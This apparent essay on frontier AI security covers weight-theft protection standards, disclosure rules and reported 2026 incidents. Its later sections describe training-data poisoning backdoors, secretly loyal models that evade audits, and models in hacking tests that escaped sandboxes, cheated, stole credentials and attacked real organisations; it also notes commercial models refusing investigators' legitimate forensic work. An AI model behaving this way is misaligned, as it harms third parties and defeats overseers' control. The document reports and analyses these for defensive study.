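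Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as the current version in early December 2026. It describes two main levels of security. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, developers should take precautions against opportunistic theft. If it could replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind, or automate AI research, they should have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". This second standard is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

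The recommendation is also weaker than its stated aim. For automated research, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft wouldn't significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe, even one caused by teams backed by top-tier states. But RAND designed SL4 to stop a state's standard operations, not its top-priority ones, and the SL5 Task Force treats the automation of research as the main reason to move up to SL5. Anthropic qualifies the requirement by saying that it depends on the strongest plausible attacker, so developers that were all under a credible safety regime, for example, wouldn't have to treat one another as threats.

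Anthropic argues against committing alone because a careful developer that stopped to improve its safeguards would let less careful ones set the pace. This argument has some force in security, because a state can steal from whichever leading developer has the weakest defenses. If three companies have models of similar ability, perfect security at one of them removes much less than a third of the danger. It removes much more if that company is well ahead, and Anthropic has accepted a stricter rule for that case. If it has a model that can automate research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

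In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because the company promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one. His description of the text is fair, but an unenforceable promise to reach SL5 would not have made SL5 possible.

The company's security work is probably better evidence than the wording. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed its study of isolated networks to work on more ordinary improvements, and said early discussions had left it sceptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype, started using some of the necessary controls, and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it hadn't focused on the physical protection they would need. Its target for most of the ordinary improvements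 is July 2027, some months after the earliest date it thinks AI could automate research.

### What governments would have to do

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) considers what a government would have to add if companies can't reach the highest security levels alone. It examines seven American systems for making companies follow security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The study is also from RAND and was partly funded by Open Philanthropy, though RAND says donors don't influence its findings. In each industry, the overseers had concluded that market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate protection. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a developer whose weights are stolen bears only part of the harm.

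The systems that worked all had a body with enough authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to check that companies met them; and penalties for those that didn't. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps remained. A law that required developers to reach SL4 but didn't fund inspectors who could verify it would therefore probably achieve little.

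Mitch and colleagues describe three forms such a system could take for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department with power over every developer of high-risk models. Developers would have to register their models and submit security plans. The government would inspect the developers, try to break into their systems and, if necessary, suspend their operations. In a milder form, only developers that wanted to sell to the federal government would have to meet its standards. In the third, the industry would run its own certification scheme, and a company that fell short would lose its certificate.

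The researchers judge that only the strictest scheme has a high chance of protecting against states, and that it would also burden the industry most. Companies can stay out of the weaker schemes if the requirements are too demanding. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, but this reasoning is hard to dispute for SL4 and SL5, where the measures are expensive and a competitor that skipped them would move faster. Thiergart has also suggested rewarding developers that reach a given level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

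Enforcement would be enough only if developers knew how to meet the standard. An inspector can make a company install secure doors, but can't enable it to invent a chip that nobody sells or detect a spy whom only an intelligence agency could identify. Those tasks would require government help, which Mitch and colleagues discuss under a fourth approach, voluntary cooperation, in which agencies would share intelligence about attackers and give developers more access to government vetting and testing teams. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach lowest for security on its own. But a developer aiming for SL5 would need the same help under any of the other approaches, and agencies could start providing some of it without waiting for a new regulator.

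## How well the leading developers are protected now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remain vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies are at or just below SL3, the security level at which a developer should be able to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not a state. Reuters could not verify the story and got no immediate reply from either company, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

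### What the December ratings are worth

The ratings come from security reviews. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic disputed how they had been characterised, saying that RAND had done the reviews without access to its internal systems. If so, that is a serious limitation, because an outsider can read a company's policies and talk to former employees, but can't see who holds the keys to the machines that store the weights, or whether the alarms work. Such a reviewer might miss good defences that the company keeps quiet about, or a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server, so the true level could be higher or lower than the rating. Faisal doesn't report any claim by Anthropic that it has reached a higher level.

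Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council at the White House and has since examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, rates frontier companies' security slightly higher, as broadly equivalent to SL3. These judgements agree fairly well, but they may not be independent, because people who study this subject tend to know one another and read the same documents.

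The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 may come partly from definitions. RAND's third class of attackers includes disgruntled employees, while Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025. From these definitions alone, a company could meet every ASL-3 requirement and still fall short of SL3.

Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow model development. She also wants the government to give companies classified assessments of the threat. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, put more of the blame on the companies. She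 said they could do much more and "should frankly be required to", and Faisal reports that she saw a mismatch between what they say about risk and what they spend on security. Both could be right, because companies could fix many of the gaps below SL3 by spending more but would need help they can't buy for much of what lies above it.

According to news from the same day, US officials told the New York Times that they suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and can target many organisations in quick succession. The Jerusalem Post notes that Reuters couldn't verify this story either. If it's true, the attackers got into organisations that have been trying to keep out foreign spies for far longer than any AI company has existed. RAND estimates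 that a leading state can run more than 100 standard operations a year. Automation would make that estimate look low, because the number of operations would depend less on skilled staff.

The ratings apply to model weights, but AI companies have other secrets worth stealing. On 2 December the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other agencies added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. A description of such a discovery might fill only a few pages, so it could leak in an email even if the company had excellent controls on copying a terabyte of weights.

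### What the companies say

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on the security of its model weights, which is summarised in a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company designed its ASL-3 protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, can yet stop these attackers.

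So Anthropic's own account of its security is close to the rating it disputed. The two differ mainly on whether the company reliably stops attackers below state level.

Anthropic lists ten controls. Two people have to approve access to the weights, only approved programs can run on the relevant machines, and staff log in with physical security keys from authorised devices. Staff with special cloud privileges have to verify their identity again every hour. The company restricts where in the cloud files can be stored, divides its network into segments, and rejects sensitive commands that come from unapproved locations. It also limits how fast data can leave and monitors the whole system for unusual behaviour.

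The list is sensible, and several items match RAND's measures for SL3. But Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten items, then removed the caveats from the public version without saying which items they applied to. Caveats can matter a great deal, since a limit on outgoing data, for example, could delay a theft by months or by only a few hours, depending on where it is set. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold such details, which would help an attacker choose where to start, but without them outsiders can't judge how strong the controls are.

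The company also expects the job to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies in quality. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps less skilled attackers do what only experts could do before. And as Anthropic gets better at blocking other ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as distillation and fake accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. A company that put all its effort into stopping distillers might push the best-resourced of them to try theft instead.

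OpenAI gives out much less technical information. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". In August 2025 the company hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Its offices have turnstiles, "tented spaces" and meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have alarmed the industry.

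Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. Before listing its shares in November, it warned investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that states or competitors might pressure its staff.

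Most of these measures concern people and buildings, where outsiders can see changes. RAND's experts thought the companies had a serious weakness in this area. But office turnstiles don't protect against software flaws in a distant data centre, and having a former spy chief on the board doesn't show that anyone has followed his advice.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework states its security targets using RAND's levels. The targets start at about SL2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and are higher for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Using RAND's levels makes the targets unusually easy to compare with others', but they are not evidence that the company has met them.

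### The dispute over Anthropic's earlier standard

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. It described the security half as protecting model weights against non-state attackers and admitted that its first attempt would "almost certainly not be perfect". An outside critic later argued that Anthropic probably wasn't meeting the standard.

Anthropic rents most of the computers its models run on from cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, and Google also develops rival models. Some employees of those companies control the machines that hold Claude's weights. ASL-3 is supposed to stop corporate spies, and a cloud company that decided to steal the weights would be one. The critic argued that if Anthropic couldn't stop such a theft, it was breaking its own policy.

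Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who compared security with alignment in 2023, had by then joined Anthropic and replied to the criticism. The main disagreement was over who counts as an insider. Anthropic classed someone at a cloud company with that kind of access as a sophisticated insider, a group the standard excludes. The critic agreed that someone may be allowed to work with the weights but not to copy them to new machines or handle them unlogged, and that doing so could reasonably be called a breach. But he still counted hundreds of people who had the opportunity and a motive to take the weights, many of them employed by companies whose interests differ from Anthropic's. He thought few readers of the policy would have guessed that it classed such people as insiders.

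The critic has the stronger argument about the wording. Most people would take "insider" to mean an employee, and would expect protection from corporate espionage to cover the corporations best placed to attempt it. Anthropic's reading is possible, though, and a cloud company would take an enormous legal and commercial risk by stealing from one of its largest customers. Theft by a single employee acting alone would be more likely.

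Neither side could settle whether the weights were safe. That would require knowing which people at each cloud company can access which machines, whether the chips keep the weights encrypted while computing with them, and what happens when somebody tries to copy them. The cloud companies and Anthropic know some of this, but they have security and commercial reasons not to publish it. Only the policy is public, so outsiders are left arguing about what it means.

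Reviews by trusted outsiders could help, but they have been limited so far. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of one part of Anthropic's August report, on the danger of models acting against their developer's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report and that the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Still, reading a company's account of itself can reveal bad reasoning but not missing security measures, and this review didn't cover the theft of weights.

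METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has announced more access for independent evaluators. The day the Financial Times published the ratings, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can already demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it hadn't done so by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

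### Known thefts and break-ins

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the breach as evidence that security lapses at leading AI developers are not new. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public, on the grounds that nobody had stolen information about customers or partners, and it did not tell the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

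The hacker's theft is an example of algorithmic insights leaking through chat, the hardest route to close. It is unclear how much the stolen material was worth, because employees discussing a new method may reveal the important idea or may mention it only in terms that make sense to colleagues.

The indictment Aschenbrenner cited was of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. The files Ding copied in 2022 and 2023 described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They would help someone build a data centre for training models, but they didn't include a model's weights. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets in January 2026. A court partly reversed the outcome in August, which affects which crimes he committed but not how easily he got the files out.

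In April 2026 a few contractors gained access to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still restricting it to selected companies. The contractors, who worked for firms that label data for Anthropic, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the contractors didn't take any model weights or customer data or get into Anthropic's main network.

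Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but that quick response is little evidence of how long the access would have lasted without the tip. The contractors could use the model only until Anthropic cut them off, which is the main difference between stealing access and stealing weights. Still, for a couple of weeks they had much of what a thief would want from the most restricted model Anthropic had announced. Someone looking for software flaws could have found many in that time.

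Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that people taking part in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. Such a breach can be less serious than it sounds, because companies set up these programmes so that friendly hackers find the holes first, and getting into a service that customers use does not by itself mean reaching the model's weights. Still, the breach suggests that a rival's model can now find weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff have missed.

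The best-known leaks of model weights began with someone who had a legitimate copy. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online while Meta was still sharing them only with approved researchers. In January 2024 a version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer. Encryption and guards at the developers' own data centres would not have prevented either leak.

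In an April 2025 report, Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, made the much more alarming claim that Chinese human and electronic spying probably already gives China access to American developers' most important secrets, including model weights, according to War on the Rocks (2025). The consultancy had unusual access to insiders. Its researchers also told TIME that today's best AI data centres are open to theft, that those under construction probably are too, and that it might be impossible to upgrade dozens of sites later (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). But the claim about China is a judgement of what its spies can do, and it doesn't identify a stolen model or the date of a theft.

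These cases include stolen designs, misused access and leaked weights, but not a confirmed theft of the weights of a closed frontier model.

### Who would have to report a theft

A developer that discovered such a theft might not have to tell the public. Three sets of rules matter most to the American companies.

| Rule | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, if it results in death or injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
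| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for companies that signed it | Serious security breaches, including the theft of weights | The EU's AI Office | 5 days |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rules of 2023, for companies with listed shares | Security incidents that the company judges important to investors | The public | 4 business days after making that judgement |

SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, which excludes most of the cases that matter here. If a state stole a model to speed up its own research, nobody would have been hurt yet, so the developer wouldn't have to report the theft. A report made after somebody had died would come too late to warn anyone, and it would go to officials, who will publish only anonymous summaries. The law is more useful in requiring the largest developers to publish how they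 secure unreleased weights and in protecting employees who report catastrophic dangers.

The companies' voluntary reports don't fill the gap either. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) leaves requirements such as SB 53's to separate compliance documents, so a reader can't use the risk reports to work out what the company has told California.

The European code comes closest to requiring a report of the theft itself, whatever the thief does next. But it applies only to companies that signed it, and the AI Office does not have to tell the public. The American rules for listed companies do lead to public disclosure, and they have applied to Anthropic since it listed in November 2026 and to Google's parent company for longer. However, the company decides whether an incident is important to investors, and the US attorney general can delay the announcement if it would endanger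 national security. The government might want such a delay if a foreign state stole a frontier model.

All three rules also depend on the company noticing a theft, and a monitoring system can fail without anyone realising. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that a setting meant for internal use had turned off its biological-weapons filters on the platforms its contractors used. The filters were off for eleven months and about 133 million exchanges, and the same setting had turned off the records that would have revealed the problem. No weights were at stake, but Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

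The company chose to publish this, and Zvi Mowshowitz praised it in *Anthropic Risk Report* for disclosing alarming facts it could have withheld. He said the company's report had moderately improved his view overall, provided that it wasn't leaving out the worst, which outsiders can't check.

### What silence shows

Some invented numbers show how little can be learned from the lack of a confirmed theft. Suppose someone believes there was a 30% chance that a state stole a leading model's weights this year. If it did, there was a 50% chance that the developer noticed, and a 40% chance that the news then became public. Together these give only a 20% chance that outsiders would have heard about a real theft. Hearing nothing should therefore lower the estimate from 30% to about 26%:

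(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 0.26

If developers noticed 90% of thefts and the public heard about 90% of those, the same lack of public reports would lower the estimate to about 8%. Better monitoring and stricter reporting laws would make a lack of reports much more reassuring, even if they didn't prevent any thefts.

The lack of a publicly known theft is better evidence about criminals than about states. A gang that stole a frontier model would probably demand a ransom, sell copies or publish it to show off, and any of these would be hard to keep secret. A state would have reason to keep quiet, because it would want to keep using what it had taken and would worry about retaliation. American intelligence agencies might find out and also say nothing, to avoid revealing how they knew. So the lack of a known theft fits quite well with SL3, a level that should stop most criminals, but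 it is very little evidence of whether SL3 has stopped a state.

There is also decent evidence that the Chinese company Moonshot didn't have the weights of the best American models in July 2026. If it had, Kimi K3 would probably not have done so much worse than those models at turning known browser flaws into attacks. Moonshot also relied heavily on distillation, and a company has little reason to ask a model millions of questions through fake accounts if it already has the weights. This is weaker evidence that the Chinese state lacked them, because an intelligence agency with a stolen copy might well keep it from a company that was about to publish its next model for anyone to download.

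## Sabotage, AI systems that leave their test environments, and checking of agreements

Besides theft, AI security now covers tampering with models, break-ins by models into systems their developers never meant them to reach, and checks on whether governments are keeping to an agreement. The case for working on these problems relies on different evidence from the case for preventing theft.

### Planting something in the training data

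Developers use text scraped from websites in the first stage of training, called pretraining. In post-training, they use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone can put text on a website that may end up in the pretraining data, but it usually takes an insider, a contractor or a hacker to change the post-training examples.

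Something planted in the first stage might not survive the second. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by building small models from scratch and turning them into agents that do tasks by typing commands into a computer. They added fake technical documents, which made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, and kept all the later training clean. The documents described it as routine for file paths containing the word "anthropic" to go with a particular command, which downloads and runs whatever program the attacker has put online.

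The researchers then gave the largest finished model tasks that mentioned such paths, trying each 32 times. For 93% of the tasks, the model issued the attacker's command at least once. It almost never did so without the trigger, and its scores on ordinary tests matched a clean model's, so a developer who checked only its abilities would not have noticed the attack. Hu and colleagues think the documents taught the model something false, and that post-training taught it to use tools but did not correct the false information.

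The attack may be less dependable than the 93% suggests. An average success rate of 8% per attempt would produce that figure over 32 attempts, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. But even that rate could be enough for an attacker, because thousands of people might use the same agent and the command may need to run only once.

The amount of text an attacker has to plant depends on the attacker's goal. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The same number worked on models with 600 million weights and with 13 billion, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. If this holds in general, attackers don't need to plant more documents when the training set is larger.

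Gibberish is of little use to a saboteur, though, and planting more useful behaviour seems to take far more text. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to get their main result. A version with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, worked on 20% of tasks with the full set of documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success rose with model size, but Kimi K3 has 700 times as many weights as the largest model they tested. Further training on clean data may also weaken a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues found that it gradually weakened one that made a model switch from English to German.

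### Secret loyalties

A backdoor like these links one trigger to one action, whereas a secret loyalty could affect a model's behavior in situations nobody specified in advance.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version by training three models, the largest with 32 billion weights, to encourage extremist users to commit violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations, and in at most 1% of conversations where the violence would have helped a different politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

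Auditors then questioned the models and tried several ways of provoking the behaviour. When they didn't know which politician the models favoured, they found nothing, even if they knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once they knew the politician, their best method worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others. The auditors could only read the models' answers, so methods that examine a model's internal calculations might do better.

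Screening the training data worked better than questioning the models. The researchers mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and asked another AI model to rate a random sample of 100. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When about 3% was harmful, one in three of the worst-rated conversations was planted. These samples are tiny, but a single suspicious file can be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more skilled attacker might write training data that looks innocent.

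Retraining a compromised model may not fix it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes earlier work in which developers tried to remove a backdoor by training the model on attacks. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

### Why sabotage could be worse than theft

Unlike a thief, a saboteur doesn't need chips to run the model, because the victim runs it on its own chips and gives it access to its systems. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, more than 60% of US federal employees now use AI daily, and agencies are introducing it into intelligence analysis and military operations.

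Banerjee also imagines a scenario in late 2028 in which AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence has spent billions finding flaws in thousands of separate programs, but defenders soon fix many of those flaws. A spy who could corrupt the model that writes the code might insert flaws into all of those programs at once.

The damage could also outlast the model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which secretly loyal models take over AI research and tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty. This possibility is the most alarming and also the most speculative. Until models have that much control over training, a saboteur has to start again every few months, when the developer replaces its model. Sabotage also gives an attacker less certain results than theft, because a thief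 can test a stolen model, while a saboteur who has poisoned some websites may never learn whether the poisoning worked.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions one case in which a deployed frontier model consulted a specific person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is evidence that a model can favour someone without its users knowing, but not that anyone deliberately made it do so.

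Much of the defence is familiar security work. A specialist can restrict who may change the training data and code, require a second person to approve changes, and record where each file came from. She can also take a cryptographic fingerprint of every approved file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it again just before training. This catches someone who swaps a file after approval, but not text that was already poisoned when the developer copied it from the web. Hu and colleagues therefore put more hope in limiting what a finished agent can do, for example by requiring a person to confirm risky commands.

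The hardest saboteur to stop may be an executive at the security team's own company, who could want a model that is loyal to him. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that developers trust nobody with access to the training systems by default, "including for executives". For that rule to work, the people enforcing it would have to be hard for executives to dismiss.

### The break-ins of 2026

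In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations.

OpenAI was testing several models with its usual safeguards reduced. Each model worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models found flaws in the service, some of them previously unknown, and used it to get online and to leave messages for one another. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this.

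The models were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their messages. The models looked for answers on outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most already had the right answer by then, but they wrongly expected the test to check how they had found it. They continued for days without improving their scores.

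According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Such tampering would have been much worse, because other people download and run those models.

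OpenAI had several chances to stop this. A team noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. After the software service crashed on 4 July, the security team repaired it and restarted the tests without realising what the models had been doing.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, when the company didn't yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI says that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it hadn't applied that monitoring to these tests.

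Hugging Face's investigators also had trouble getting AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused, because the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases found in a review of about 141,000 test runs, and the company found a fourth in August. All four involved tests built by Irregular, the security company led by one of RAND's co-authors. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open.

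| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic's first assessment put it no higher than the other cases |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Took passwords and keys, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software | 15 real systems ran it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
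| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest case dated from January, so Anthropic went at least six months without noticing it.

Anthropic now thinks the models in these cases were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. In July it had considered the cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation, but it withdrew that view in September after closer study. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's decision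 to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the case.

The revised account is more convincing because it rests on experiments as well as on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also means closing the connection would have prevented the harm without removing the tendency. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

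According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Meta also reported a similar case, and the UK AI Security Institute described another in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, although the EU's AI Act exempts research and some lawyers doubt that it covers internal tests.

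### Treating a model as an insider

In security terms, these models were insiders, because they started with legitimate access and went beyond it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, argues that some of the methods organisations use against human insiders also work against AI ones. The break-ins support this, since many of the failures were ordinary. Somebody left a connection open, staff dismissed an alarm, and one team didn't tell another what it knew.

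The remedies are also ordinary. A security engineer can give a model only the access its task needs, check that a closed network is actually closed, make sure someone reads the logs, and decide in advance who can stop a test. These measures don't require knowing whether a model "wants" anything. But they have to work faster than they would against a person, because many copies of a model can work through the night and share what they find.

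Models differ from employees in other ways too. Fear of prison deters many people, but there is no reason to expect it to deter a model. However, a developer can retrain a model, which is not possible with a corrupt administrator. When OpenAI reran its test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

Neither company describes a model copying its own weights to escape its developer, the outcome people in AI safety fear most. Anthropic says Claude never deliberately tried to escape and never pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. The break-ins show that current models can get through a leading developer's defences when they have a reason to, but they are much weaker evidence of how often models would have one outside a hacking test.

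### Proving how chips are used

Governments that agree not to train models above a certain size will want to check on one another, but none will want inspectors to read its models' weights or learn its methods. They could start by tracking chips, because training a frontier model takes so many of them.

The cryptographic method that 80,000 Hours mentions, "signed attestations", would rely on a registry of chips. The manufacturer puts a secret number, the private key, inside each chip and gives the registry a matching public key. To check on a chip, the registry sends it a new random number. The chip uses its private key to turn the number into a signature, which anyone with the public key can verify but only the holder of the private key could have produced. Because the number is different every time, the owner can't reuse an earlier reply.

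The time the reply takes also limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Texas gets its answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way:

greatest possible distance = 300 km per millisecond × 5 milliseconds = 1,500 km

That rules out China. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. The method can therefore show that a chip hasn't left the continent, but not which building it is in.

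Cryptography alone proves only that whoever replied has the key. If the owner could get the key out of the chip, another machine in Texas could reply while the chip worked in a secret data centre abroad. So the chip has to protect its key even from its owner, and its packaging should show whether anyone has opened it. This is harder than guarding an ordinary server in a building that the company's security team controls, because the suspect has the chip and may also have a government laboratory and months to study it.

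Even if the registry worked perfectly, a chip's location wouldn't show whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need further evidence about the chip's calculations that revealed as little as possible about the model. The registry would also miss any chips that a country had made in secret. A government might reasonably suspect that a reporting device designed by its rival was also a spying device, so both sides would have to be able to examine the design.

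80,000 Hours offers these techniques as examples of what specialists might work on, not as a finished system. Demand for such a system may grow. Anthropic said in its September report that it supported a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development, and companies can't verify one another's pace without a system like this.

### One career or several

Tampering clearly fits the usual definition of information security, and so do the break-ins, at least from the victim's side. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities, replaced its passwords and keys, and called in forensic specialists, as it would have done after an attack by people.

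AI control is only partly a security job for the developer. OpenAI's response included stronger isolation and tighter control of access to weights. Security engineers know how to provide both, and these measures limit the damage an unreliable model can do. The response also included training models to stop when a task is impossible. This is meant to make the models more reliable, and it is alignment research rather than security work.

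Verifying agreements is the least like other security work of the three, because it makes people disclose information they might prefer to hide and shows that it is true, whereas most security work keeps information from people who shouldn't have it. But the skills are very similar. Designing a chip that keeps a key from its owner is much the same engineering problem as designing one that keeps a model's weights from a data centre's staff, so a hardware specialist could move from one to the other.

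The category is therefore a reasonable guide to who could do the work, but a poor way to estimate how much good the work does. 80,000 Hours says that most of the worst outcomes from AI are "downstream of security failures", and its examples include a major power carrying out a secret training run. That might break a treaty, but it needn't involve a break-in. If every undetected breach of an agreement counts as a security failure, security failures account for a very large share of AI risk by definition. But that definition doesn't increase what an engineer who guards one company's weights can do about a secret training run.

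## Harm that better security could do

Someone could succeed at this work and still make the world more dangerous. Abbey Chaver, who surveyed AI security for the funder Coefficient Giving and wants more people to enter the field, accepts that better security could concentrate power or provoke a rival to strike first. She calls these objections reasonable but doesn't go into them. Others discuss them, mostly in forum posts and strategy papers.

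### A bigger prize for winning

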